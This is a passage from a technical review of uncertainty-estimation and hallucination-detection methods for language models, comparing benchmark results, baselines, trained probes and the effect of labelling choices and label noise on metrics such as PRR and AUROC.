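where *p* is the sequence probability of the returned answer and sᵢ its similarity to the *i*-th sample. The answer "Haruki Murakami", with a sequence probability of 0.36 and agreement from six of ten samples, gets 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.26. Because the formula is a product, a low value of either factor makes the whole score low. On long answers the first factor hardly varies. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a sequence probability of about 0.00003, so 1 − p is practically 1 and CoCoA in this form reduces to disagreement with the samples.

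| Method | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probabilities of the written tokens | Practically none |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of all possible tokens | Practically none |
| CCP | Probabilities of the likeliest alternatives | Entailment checks at each token |
| TokenSAR | Probabilities of the written tokens | A similarity check for each token |
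| P(True) | Probability of one token | One more model call |
| Verbalised confidence | Text | None, or one more call |
| Lexical similarity | Text | Several sampled answers |
| Degree matrix, EigV, eccentricity | Text | Several samples, entailment checks on all pairs |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities, or text for the version with shares | Several samples, entailment checks on pairs |
| SAR | Probabilities | Several samples, similarity checks on tokens and pairs |
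| CoCoA | Probability of the returned answer | Several samples, one similarity check for each |

Ten samples form 45 pairs, so checking entailment in both directions takes 90 runs of the small model. White-box methods also differ in the access they need. Kang and colleagues use "gray-box" for services that supply token probabilities but not internal states, and most of the white-box methods in this table would work with such services.

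### What LM-Polygraph found

Vashurin and colleagues tested 28 scores under the same conditions in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. Four of its seven datasets for selective generation contain questions: CoQA (about a conversation), TriviaQA (general knowledge), MMLU (multiple choice) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Two contain sentences to translate into English, one from French and one from German, and XSum contains news articles to summarise. The researchers used at most 2,000 test items from each dataset except MMLU, from which they took up to 100 questions per subject. The models were Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, both without instruction tuning. PRR covers rejection up to 50%, according to the headings of the detailed results.

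On the four question datasets, no method had a higher mean PRR than sequence probability, which reached 0.48 with Mistral and 0.43 with Stable LM. CCP matched both scores, and SAR came close with 0.48 and 0.41. Lexical similarity based on ROUGE-L reached 0.46 and 0.42, slightly ahead of the entailment-based degree matrix (0.44 and 0.40) and further ahead of semantic entropy (0.43 and 0.35).

These averages hide large differences between tasks. With Stable LM, sequence probability scored 0.52 on MMLU, compared with 0.35 for the degree matrix, but on TriviaQA it scored 0.56, compared with 0.63. Vashurin and colleagues attribute the weak results of sampling methods on MMLU to its format, because samples can't differ much when there are only a few options to choose from. Sampling methods did better overall on translation and summarisation. SAR had a mean PRR of 0.26 with both models. The degree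 matrix had 0.25 with Mistral and 0.26 with Stable LM, while sequence probability had 0.18 with Mistral and 0.12 with Stable LM.

P(True) was mostly no better than random. Its mean PRR on questions was −0.03 for Mistral and 0.03 for Stable LM. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. They also tested text-only methods on instruction-tuned versions of the two models and on GPT-4o-mini. On MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, the best form of verbalised confidence scored 0.44 and the best sampling method scored 0.32, but the sampling methods scored higher on CoQA and TriviaQA.

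CCP did best in a separate test on individual claims in generated biographies. With a Mistral model writing in English, its AUROC for detecting unsupported claims was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability and 0.62 for P(True). It also led in Arabic and Russian and roughly tied with P(True) in Chinese. Sampling methods are hard to apply to such claims because another sample of the biography may not mention the same fact.

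### Does the best method depend on length?

Vashurin and colleagues also sorted the answers from all seven datasets by length, into groups of about equal size. Selected rows and columns of their results, with AlignScore as the quality score, look like this:

| PRR by answer length, in characters | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
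| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CCP | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Sequence probability scores 0.71 on the shortest answers but 0.26 on the longest, while the degree matrix scores 0.64 and 0.63. Vashurin and colleagues recommend methods based on token probabilities for short answers, where they are competitive and need much less computation, and sampling methods for long answers.

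The evidence for the long-answer recommendation is weaker than it appears in the table, because every column mixes tasks. The reference translations and summaries both average a little over 30 tokens, but the models' translations had a mean AlignScore above 0.8 and their summaries one below 0.1. An uncertainty score can therefore get a high PRR in a column by rating summaries as more uncertain than translations, even if it cannot tell a good translation from a bad one. This probably explains much of the degree matrix's 0.77 and 0.78, since its PRR with AlignScore was only 0.21 to 0.31 on the individual translation and summarisation datasets.

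The ranking of methods also depends on the quality score. When Vashurin and colleagues graded translations with COMET, a trained metric for translation, sequence probability beat the degree matrix on both language pairs with both models. For German with Stable LM, it led by 0.50 to 0.41, but with AlignScore the degree matrix led by 0.31 to 0.11. They graded GSM8K, which has by far the longest reference answers in the benchmark at an average of 129 tokens, by accuracy. Sequence probability also beat the degree matrix there, by 0.47 to 0.34 with Mistral and 0.35 to 0.27 with Stable LM.

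The benchmark supports using sequence probability for very short answers, but it does not show that length alone makes the method fail. A comparison on long answers still needs to include sequence probability.

### How a missing baseline flatters a new method

According to Vashurin and colleagues, many studies omit sequence probability and compare their methods with entropy-based scores, which often perform worse. On MMLU with Stable LM, for example, sequence probability reached a PRR of 0.52 without extra samples, while the degree matrix reached 0.35. A comparison with only mean token entropy (0.08) and semantic entropy (0.22) would make the degree matrix look like a large improvement.

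The omission is especially misleading when the new method requires a lot of computation. If a method needs ten extra answers per question and still ranks answers worse than a number the model has already computed, there is no reason to use it on that task. It may still be useful on other tasks or for models whose probabilities aren't available, but the paper then has to support that narrower claim.

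Sequence probability is also part of several newer methods. If CoCoA beats semantic entropy, the reason could be that it combines two signals, or just that one of those signals is a strong score by itself. Only comparing CoCoA with each signal alone can distinguish these explanations. The same is true of any method that multiplies, averages or reweights existing scores.

Perplexity and sequence probability are both needed as baselines, because which one is stronger can depend on the model. On GSM8K, perplexity scored higher than sequence probability with Stable LM (0.43 to 0.35) but lower with Mistral (0.31 to 0.47). A researcher who reports only one could, even by accident, pick the weaker baseline for their model.

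### Do later comparisons agree?

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3, which they could access only through an online service. The four small models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

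The degree matrix and EigV had the best average ranks, both when the models gave only an answer and when they reasoned first. Sequence probability came next for answers alone but fell ten places with reasoning. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning varies in length and style, which adds noise to scores based on token probabilities. Semantic entropy rose six places when the models reasoned first.

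The average ranks are a rough guide at best. They combine seven metrics, three of which measure calibration (whether the scores match actual rates of correctness), and selective generation does not depend on that. Two others, the areas under the accuracy–rejection and risk–coverage curves, count one result twice. The individual results are more useful. For TriviaQA, the AUROC values were:

| Model | Sequence probability, answer only | Degree matrix, answer only | Sequence probability, with reasoning | Degree matrix, with reasoning |
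|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

When the models answer without reasoning, the ranking of methods depends on the model. On the same questions, sequence probability is well ahead on Qwen3-4B and far behind on both Llama models. Testing only Qwen3-4B would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about sequence probability from testing only Llama-3.2-3B. When the models reason, the degree matrix leads on all four.

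It also leads on all four models for GSM8K with reasoning, for example by 0.87 to 0.66 on Qwen3-4B. This contradicts the LM-Polygraph results on the same dataset. The two studies used different models, prompts and metrics, and it is unclear which difference reversed the order. Without reasoning, most of the models got nearly every GSM8K question wrong, and the margins of error on AUROC were typically three to five points. The margins are about as wide on HumanEval because the dataset is so small, so neither test can show which of two methods with similar scores is better.

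P(True) does much better in some of these tests than in LM-Polygraph. When the models gave only an answer to TriviaQA questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on Qwen3-4B, the highest of the 16 methods tested, but only 0.49 on Llama-3.2-3B. Model size alone cannot explain its failure in LM-Polygraph, because Qwen3-4B is smaller than both models Vashurin and colleagues used. Whether a model can judge its own answers has to be tested for each model, so a bad result on one is no reason to drop P(True) for others.

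Eccentricity's results vary widely between papers. In LM-Polygraph, its entailment-based version performed about as well as the degree matrix, with a PRR of 0.64 against 0.67 on TriviaQA with Mistral. Ou and colleagues report an AUROC for it of only 0.19 on TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B and reasoning, far worse than random. Reversing the order of the scores would raise this to 0.81. Since eccentricity and the degree matrix use the same similarities, a reversed sign is a more likely explanation than a real failure. Before claiming to beat a baseline, researchers should check that their version of it roughly reproduces earlier results.

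No single method is the one to beat, because the ranking of methods changes with the model and the task, as it also did for Agnimo and colleagues. A new method needs to be compared with at least one strong method of each type that its access and budget allow.

### A minimum set of baselines

| Access | Budget: one answer, at most one further call | Budget: several sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Verbalised confidence | Also lexical similarity and the entailment-based degree matrix |
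| Token probabilities | Sequence probability, perplexity, CCP, P(True) | Also lexical similarity, the entailment-based degree matrix, SAR and CoCoA |
| Internal states | The four above, and an untrained method that reads internal states, such as RAUQ | All of the above |

Answer length belongs in every cell, since it costs nothing and may rank answers surprisingly well.

When only the text of a single answer is available, verbalised confidence is almost the only untrained option. It was weak on the small models in LM-Polygraph but competitive on GPT-4o-mini. When several answers can be sampled, comparing a method with lexical similarity shows whether using an entailment model improves on simple word overlap. The degree matrix is the strongest text-only method across the two studies.

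Any comparison needs sequence probability and perplexity when token probabilities are available. CCP is also worth including because it checks meaning without sampling, although it needs the probabilities of alternative tokens, which some services restrict. P(True) should be included because of its result on Qwen3-4B. A minimum set can omit mean token entropy, because it seldom beat both sequence probability and perplexity by much and sometimes did far worse.

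SAR was among the best methods on both short and long answers in LM-Polygraph. With both models, it had a higher mean PRR than semantic entropy on question answering as well as on translation and summarisation. Semantic entropy is still useful for comparison with earlier papers, but a paper with limited space should drop it first. A new method should also be compared with CoCoA, which combines sequence probability with disagreement between samples, because each of these does better than the other in some cases.

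Density-based methods measure distance from training examples, so they should be compared with other methods that use training data. All sampling methods should use the same samples, so that none benefits from a larger or luckier draw. If a new sampling method beats only the single-answer baselines, its advantage may come from the extra samples, and any older sampling method might have gained as much from them.

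## How should methods trained on labelled answers be compared with untrained ones?

A supervised detector needs labelled answers before it can score new ones, unlike the baselines in the previous section. It may rank answers much better than they do, with almost no extra computation per answer. Researchers often list both types in one results table, but readers can only interpret such a table if they know how many labels each method used and how closely the labelled questions resemble the test questions.

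### How to build a probe

As a language model processes text, it computes a hidden state for every token at each of its layers. A hidden state is a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) from which later layers work out the next token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. To build one, an experimenter takes four steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, and label each of its answers right or wrong.
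2. Store the hidden state at one layer and one token position for each answer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the stored numbers.
4. Apply the classifier to new answers, and use its output as the uncertainty score.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the formula for a linear probe:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h)

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of fitted weights of the same length, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.4, 0.3, 1), the sum would be 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and the score 0.73.

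A probe applied to a token at the end of the question can give a warning before the model has written anything, but it cannot take the wording of the answer into account. Applying the probe near the end of the answer makes that information available.

Other supervised detectors use a different formula or different inputs. SAPLMA replaces the linear formula with a small neural network. MIND combines the last token's hidden state with the average over the whole text, and Sheeps learns which tokens to give the most weight. Lookback Lens uses attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one.

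Semantic entropy probes don't require training answers to be marked right or wrong. Instead, the experimenter samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains the probe to predict that value from a hidden state. The experimenter can then apply the probe to new questions without sampling. Like semantic entropy itself, even a perfect probe would miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

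### Trainable Attention-Based Dependency

Once a model has written a wrong word, it computes all later probabilities as if that word were right. In the answer "Haruki Murakami", the probabilities were 0.5 for "Har", 0.8 for "uki" and 0.9 for "Murakami". The last two are high because "Har" came before them, so they give little information about who won the prize.

Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, explain the problem with a simplified case in which every token is either true or false and depends only on the one before:

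P(true) = P(true | previous true) × P(previous true) + P(true | previous false) × P(previous false)

The first factor comes from the model, and P(previous true) comes from the calculation for the previous token. The probability of a true token after a false one is still missing. If it were 0.1, the confidence in "uki" would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the confidence in "Murakami" would be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.46. The average over the three tokens would be 0.47, compared with 0.73 for the raw probabilities.

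Dependencies in real text are more complicated, so Trainable Attention-Based Dependency (TAD) estimates each token's confidence with a regression. Its inputs are the probabilities of the current and preceding tokens, the attention weights between them from all layers, and TAD's own confidence scores for the preceding tokens. The training target for every token is the quality score of the whole answer. Because TAD needs its own scores as inputs, the researchers train it twice, first on probabilities alone and then with the first round's predictions added. The uncertainty of an answer is one minus its average token confidence. Linear regression did slightly better than a small neural network, by an average of 0.013 PRR.

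In the 2024 version of *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues trained the regression to predict the missing probability itself. Researchers who use TAD as a baseline should therefore state which version they ran.

### Distance from familiar text

Density-based methods measure how unusual a hidden state is. The experimenter collects hidden states from example texts and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new hidden state *h* is

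d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary squared distance from the mean, adjusted for how much variation is normal in each direction. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. A state two units from the mean in only the first number has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while one two units away in only the second has a distance of 2²/1 = 4. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second mean, fitted to a broad collection of text, so it measures how unusual an answer is for this task in particular.

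Neither distance needs correctness labels unless the experimenter fits the mean to correct answers only. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) presents SATRMD, which computes distances for each token at several layers and then fits a linear regression that turns them into a score. The regression is fitted to correctness labels, so SATRMD is a supervised detector even though its inputs need no labels.

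Distance alone can miss errors because a hallucinated answer does not always have unusual hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations based on learned associations with the subject from those detached from the input. The model produces the first kind through much the same recall process as correct facts, and their hidden states overlap with those of correct answers. Murakami could be an example, since the press has named him as a Nobel favourite for years. The model has no associations to recall for an invented bookshop, so a description of it is more likely to have unusual hidden states.

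A probe has an advantage over a distance here because right and wrong answers can be equally close to the mean but on opposite sides of it, and a probe can learn from labels which side is which. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found linear directions in hidden states that separate correct from incorrect recall before the model writes its answer. The two papers reach different conclusions about how much hidden states reveal, but both conclusions could be right for the data each paper used. Probes would score well on a test set full of obscure subjects and less well on one built from popular misconceptions.

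### What happens on an unfamiliar dataset

The better supervised detectors clearly outperform untrained scores on data like their training data. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues compared seven supervised detectors with 15 untrained scores on eleven datasets, using PRR up to 50% rejection. With Llama 3.1 8B, TAD had the highest mean PRR, 0.55, followed by Sheeps with 0.51 and Lookback Lens with 0.50. The best untrained score, sequence probability, reached 0.34. Two of the supervised detectors, SAPLMA and Factoscope, did worse than sequence probability.

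The researchers then trained each detector on all their question-answering datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. The means over the same five test datasets are:

| Method | Mean PRR, trained on the test dataset's own training data | Mean PRR, trained on other question datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeps | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| TAD | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| SATRMD | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.52 | 0.27 |
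| MIND | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| SAPLMA | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Factoscope | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Sequence probability (no training) | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Five of the seven detectors beat sequence probability in the first column, but only TAD does in the second. Its lead is 0.015 and comes from three of the five datasets. Sequence probability is better on the other two, MMLU and GSM8K. On summarisation and translation, the same detectors, including TAD, all did much worse than sequence probability.

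Some of the in-domain advantage can also come from recognising which task a response belongs to. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied RAGTruth, which contains questions about passages, summaries, and texts written from structured data. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-based texts, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags all data-based texts and nothing else reaches an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of any response. On the same test, semantic entropy probes reach 0.71 and SAPLMA 0.70.

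A detector can easily pick up this shortcut. The prompts for data-based texts use the structured-data format JSON, and a linear probe recognised them from the hidden states without error. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe for hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.80 over the whole dataset, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. On SQuAD, another set of questions about passages, its AUROC fell to 0.51. None of the five detectors they transferred to SQuAD scored above 0.56.

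The gap between pooled and within-task results is sometimes smaller. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses hidden states from a separate model that reads the answers, reports an AUROC of 0.894 on pooled RAGTruth data and 0.859 averaged over tasks. The averaged figure better measures how well a detector separates good answers from bad ones within a task.

Other results on transfer are more encouraging, though they don't show an advantage over untrained scores. *ICR Probe* (2025) presents a detector that tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer. Its AUROC on unseen datasets was at least 0.66, higher than for SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes. Both of those methods are also trained, so an untrained score such as sequence probability could still outperform all three.

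Studies differ on whether a probe needs training data from the model it will be used on. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a probe for Mistral Small 24B worked about as well when trained on text from Llama 3.1 8B as on Mistral's own text, with AUROC differences of at most 0.02. *HACK* (2025), which studies errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, found that probes detected a model's errors less well when their training data was not specific to that model. The results may differ because whether a model had the knowledge to answer correctly depends on the model, whereas whether a named person exists does not.

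### Labels in methods that look untrained

Labels can also influence a method that has no obvious training step, such as the ensemble in UQLM, a Python toolkit. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe their framework as "zero-resource", meaning that it needs no reference text or database when it scores an answer. The framework offers text-only scores, token probabilities and LLM judges, and the ensemble is their weighted average, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A search program chooses the weights that give the highest AUROC on graded answers.

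Bouchard and Chauhan tested four models on six benchmarks with 1,000 questions each. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each set of ensemble weights was fitted on 800 graded answers and tested on the remaining 200. The ensemble had a higher AUROC than every individual score in 18 of the 24 comparisons. One exception was GPT-4o on AI2-ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the average token probability alone had a higher AUROC than the ensemble.

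The count of 18 is biased towards the ensemble in one way and against it in another. The ensemble used 800 labels from the benchmark on which it was tested, while the individual scores needed none. But Bouchard and Chauhan compared it with whichever individual score did best on the test answers, which nobody could have known in advance. Their result is good evidence that an ensemble is worth fitting for someone who already has hundreds of graded answers of the right kind. Someone with no labels would need to know how well the ensemble does with equal weights, which would also show how much of the gain comes from combining the scores and how much from the labels.

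The use of labels can be even harder to notice when they only tune hyperparameters. ReDeEP detects hallucinations from the model's attention to a supplied text and from how strongly the model's stored knowledge alters its hidden states. It doesn't fit a classifier, but someone must choose its hyperparameters. With Llama 3 8B, Dubanowska and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when the hyperparameters were tuned on Dolly, but 0.50, no better than random, when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

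Choosing a probe's layer on the test set has a similar effect. Suppose an experimenter tests 32 worthless probes, one per layer, on 200 right and 200 wrong answers. Each AUROC will vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the 32 will average 0.56, so reporting only that layer makes a worthless probe appear to work. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but it can be avoided by choosing the layer on other data. For their test on SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues kept the layers that had worked best on RAGTruth.

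Measures such as F1, unlike PRR and AUROC, depend on a single threshold for the uncertainty score, and choosing that threshold also requires labels. Bouchard and Chauhan handle this properly by choosing a threshold for each individual score on the same data they use to tune the ensemble.

### A fair protocol

The first requirement is that both kinds of method get the same labelled answers. If a probe is trained on 500, the experimenter can use the same 500 to choose the best untrained score and its settings, such as the number of samples. The main comparison is then between the probe and the untrained score with the highest PRR on those answers. The results should also include a score that the experimenter chose beforehand without using any labels, such as sequence probability, because a reader without labelled data can only use a score chosen that way.

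Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, point out that finding the best individual score already requires labels, so fitting an ensemble to them takes almost no extra work. Any new probe should therefore also be compared with a simple ensemble of untrained scores. Their ensemble beat the best individual score in 30 of 32 comparisons, with four models from Google and OpenAI. Like Bouchard and Chauhan, they chose the individual score using the test answers, which favours that score. However, they also report the best of four ways of fitting the ensemble, apparently chosen using the test answers too, so the comparison is less strict than it seems.

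Fitting a detector and combining it with other scores require separate data. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and only 600 labelled answers, an unrestricted linear probe can almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. An ensemble fitted to the same 600 answers would therefore give the probe nearly all the weight. Any mixture of trained and untrained scores needs separate data for the two steps, including Phillips and colleagues' combination of entropy with a correctness probe. With 1,000 labelled answers, an experimenter could use 700 to fit the probe and 300 to choose its layer and the ensemble weights, and keep the test answers out of both steps.

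All methods should also score the same answers. In Chauhan and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only score has an AUROC of 0.828, but the best score of any type has an AUROC of only 0.818. That should be impossible on identical answers, since the text-only scores are among the candidates. The text-only ensemble's lead over the full ensemble there, 0.857 to 0.822, is therefore hard to interpret.

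The main test of transfer is to leave out one dataset at a time. The experimenter fits the detector and chooses every layer, weight and setting on the other datasets, and only then tests it on the one left out. The result depends heavily on how different that dataset is from the others. Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on a companion from the same domain, such as another set of mathematics problems. The ensembles beat the best individual score in 23 of 28 cases and never lost more than 0.03 AUROC compared with training on the test dataset's own data. Most of the detectors in the table above transferred much less well. One likely reason is that the ensembles' inputs are a handful of uncertainty scores, which mean roughly the same thing on any dataset. Another is that the companion datasets are very similar. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer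 from mathematics to factual questions, or from one model to another.

A good comparison therefore reports results on the training datasets, on an unseen dataset of the same type, and on an unseen task. When a dataset mixes several tasks, the experimenter should compute PRR or AUROC within each task before averaging, and include a rule that uses only the task as input, as Dubanowska and colleagues did.

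Results at several label counts show when labelling becomes worthwhile. An experimenter might report results with 0, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labels, repeating the random draw at each count because a small set can be unrepresentative. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests on short answers, weighted averages often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression after 200 to 300, while methods based on decision trees needed more. Probes have thousands of inputs and may need even more, so a single comparison at 1,000 labels could favour a probe that would lose at 100.

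The same plot should show how much computation each method needs per answer, since needing less is often the strongest argument for a trained method. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues found that TAD added 5% to the time needed to generate an answer, while the degree matrix with five samples added 430%. A system's operator has to label answers only once for each type of question, but has to generate extra samples for every answer.

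## How are answers labelled right or wrong, and does the choice matter?

Researchers use correctness labels to train supervised detectors and to test all uncertainty methods. Human labels are expensive, so most researchers let a program or another model decide which answers are right. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automatic labels. Only 14 of the 61 checked these labels against human judgement. LLM judges were the most common choice, in 26 papers, followed by word overlap in 19 and exact or approximate matching in 14. Ilia and Aziz could not determine how answers were labelled in seven papers.

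### One answer, several labels

Suppose a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and replies "The Norwegian playwright Jon Fosse won it". The reference answer is "Jon Fosse", so the reply is correct, but some labelling functions would mark it wrong.

| Labelling function | How it works | Label for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Checks whether answer and reference are identical | Wrong |
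| ROUGE-L | Measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order | 0.44, so right with a threshold of 0.3 and wrong with 0.5 |
| Embedding similarity | Turns both texts into lists of numbers and measures how close these are | Depends on the embedding model and the threshold |
| AlignScore | Estimates how well one text supports the other | May depend on the direction, since "Jon Fosse" alone does not support "Norwegian" |
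| LLM judge | Prompts a model with the question, the reference and the answer | Very probably right |
| Human | Reads the answer | Right |
| Program check | Applies a fixed rule, such as "contains the words Jon Fosse" | Right |

The program's rule would also accept "Jon Fosse lost to Haruki Murakami".

A judge's verdict depends on what the prompt asks. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge decides only whether the answer matches the reference, not whether the answer is true. One model labels the training answers and another labels the test answers. This is a sensible precaution for supervised detectors, because a detector that had learned one judge's biases would otherwise score higher on the test for reproducing them.

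### What a threshold does

ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and AlignScore each give a number, which researchers turn into a yes-or-no label by choosing a threshold. ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply that matches the reference and the share of the reference that matches the reply. In the example, the correct reply has seven words and includes both words of the reference, so the shares are 2/7 and 1 and the score is 0.44. The wrong answer "Jon Krakauer" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.50, so no threshold can accept the correct reply and reject the wrong one.

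The ROUGE-L threshold also limits how long a correct answer can be. If the reference has two words and the answer contains both in order, the answer scores above 0.7 only if it is at most three words long. The limit is five words for a threshold of 0.5, eleven for 0.3 and 37 for 0.1. Papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey used 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When Ilia and Aziz compared labelling functions with human labels on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, ROUGE-L was among the best with a threshold of 0.1 but middling with 0.3.

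Changing the threshold can therefore change which uncertainty method performs best. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) present results in which the ranking of methods becomes unstable as the threshold moves. They see a circular problem because researchers can't observe how uncertain a model should be, so they test uncertainty scores against correctness, which also has no objective standard for open-ended answers. PRR needs no threshold for the quality scores, but if those scores come from ROUGE-L, "Jon Krakauer" would still count as the better answer.

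A large change in the labels can produce only a small change in a metric. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) evaluates one uncertainty score on 790 questions, first with labels based on word overlap and then with labels from an LLM judge. The share of answers labelled correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, partly because word overlap had left 36.5% of the answers as ambiguous. The AUROC rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. But this is a single, weak score, and changing the labels could still affect a comparison of methods if their AUROCs shift by different amounts.

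### Disagreement about labels becomes disagreement about methods

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues labelled the same answers with several versions of ROUGE and BLEU and with LLM judges, then ranked the uncertainty methods under each set of labels. The word-overlap measures disagreed substantially with the judges and with each other. On CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings also split roughly into two groups, one based on judges and the other on word overlap. AlignScore, in its default settings, produced rankings unlike either group.

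Part of the disagreement came from a software detail. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU counts matching series of up to four. The widely used implementations return zero if either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. A model that answers "Jon Fosse" would therefore get a BLEU score of zero even if the reference answer is also "Jon Fosse". Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so the problem affects a large part of the data.

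Ielanskyi and colleagues then measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labelling function after seeing the results. They recorded how often each of 14 methods ranked among the top three, first using the average over LLM judges and then using whichever labelling function favoured that method most.

| Method | Share of comparisons in the top three, average over judges | Same, with the most favourable labels |
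|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

(The greedy answer is the one a model writes by taking the most probable token at every step.) Choosing the labels put sequence probability in the top three in more than two-thirds of the comparisons, up from just over a third. Some gain is inevitable, as when an experimenter picks a probe's best layer on the test set. The practice is still unsafe, because a researcher who tries three labelling functions and reports the one with the clearest result would benefit in the same way, even without intending to mislead anyone. The remedy is to choose the labelling function before computing any results, or to report every function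 tried.

### What random label errors do

Some label errors are close to random. An LLM judge may give a different verdict on the same answer when asked again, for instance. Suppose each label is wrong with probability *p*, regardless of the answer and its uncertainty score, and the test set contains equally many right and wrong answers. AUROC compares an answer labelled wrong with one labelled right, which leaves three possibilities:

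- Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − p)². The method ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUROC.
- Both labels are incorrect, with probability p². The pair is the wrong way round, so the method appears to succeed with probability 1 − AUROC.
- One label is incorrect, with probability 2p(1 − p). Both answers are really right or both are really wrong, so the method appears to succeed half the time.

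Adding these up gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive:

AUROC with noise = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If the true AUROC is 0.80 and 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74.

The shrinkage is stronger when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes noisy labels with two rates, which makes the general case easy to work out. Let α be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and β the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong. The same reasoning then gives

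AUROC with noise = ½ + (1 − α − β) × (AUROC − ½)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge mislabels 10% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge correctly labels 90 of the 100 wrong ones as wrong, but it also labels 90 of the 900 right ones as wrong. Half of the answers labelled wrong are therefore right (α = 0.5), while only about 1% of those labelled right are wrong (β = 0.01). These errors reduce an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.65, or to 0.55 if the model is right 98% of the time. As models improve, a judge that was accurate enough for earlier models may therefore make every uncertainty method look nearly useless.

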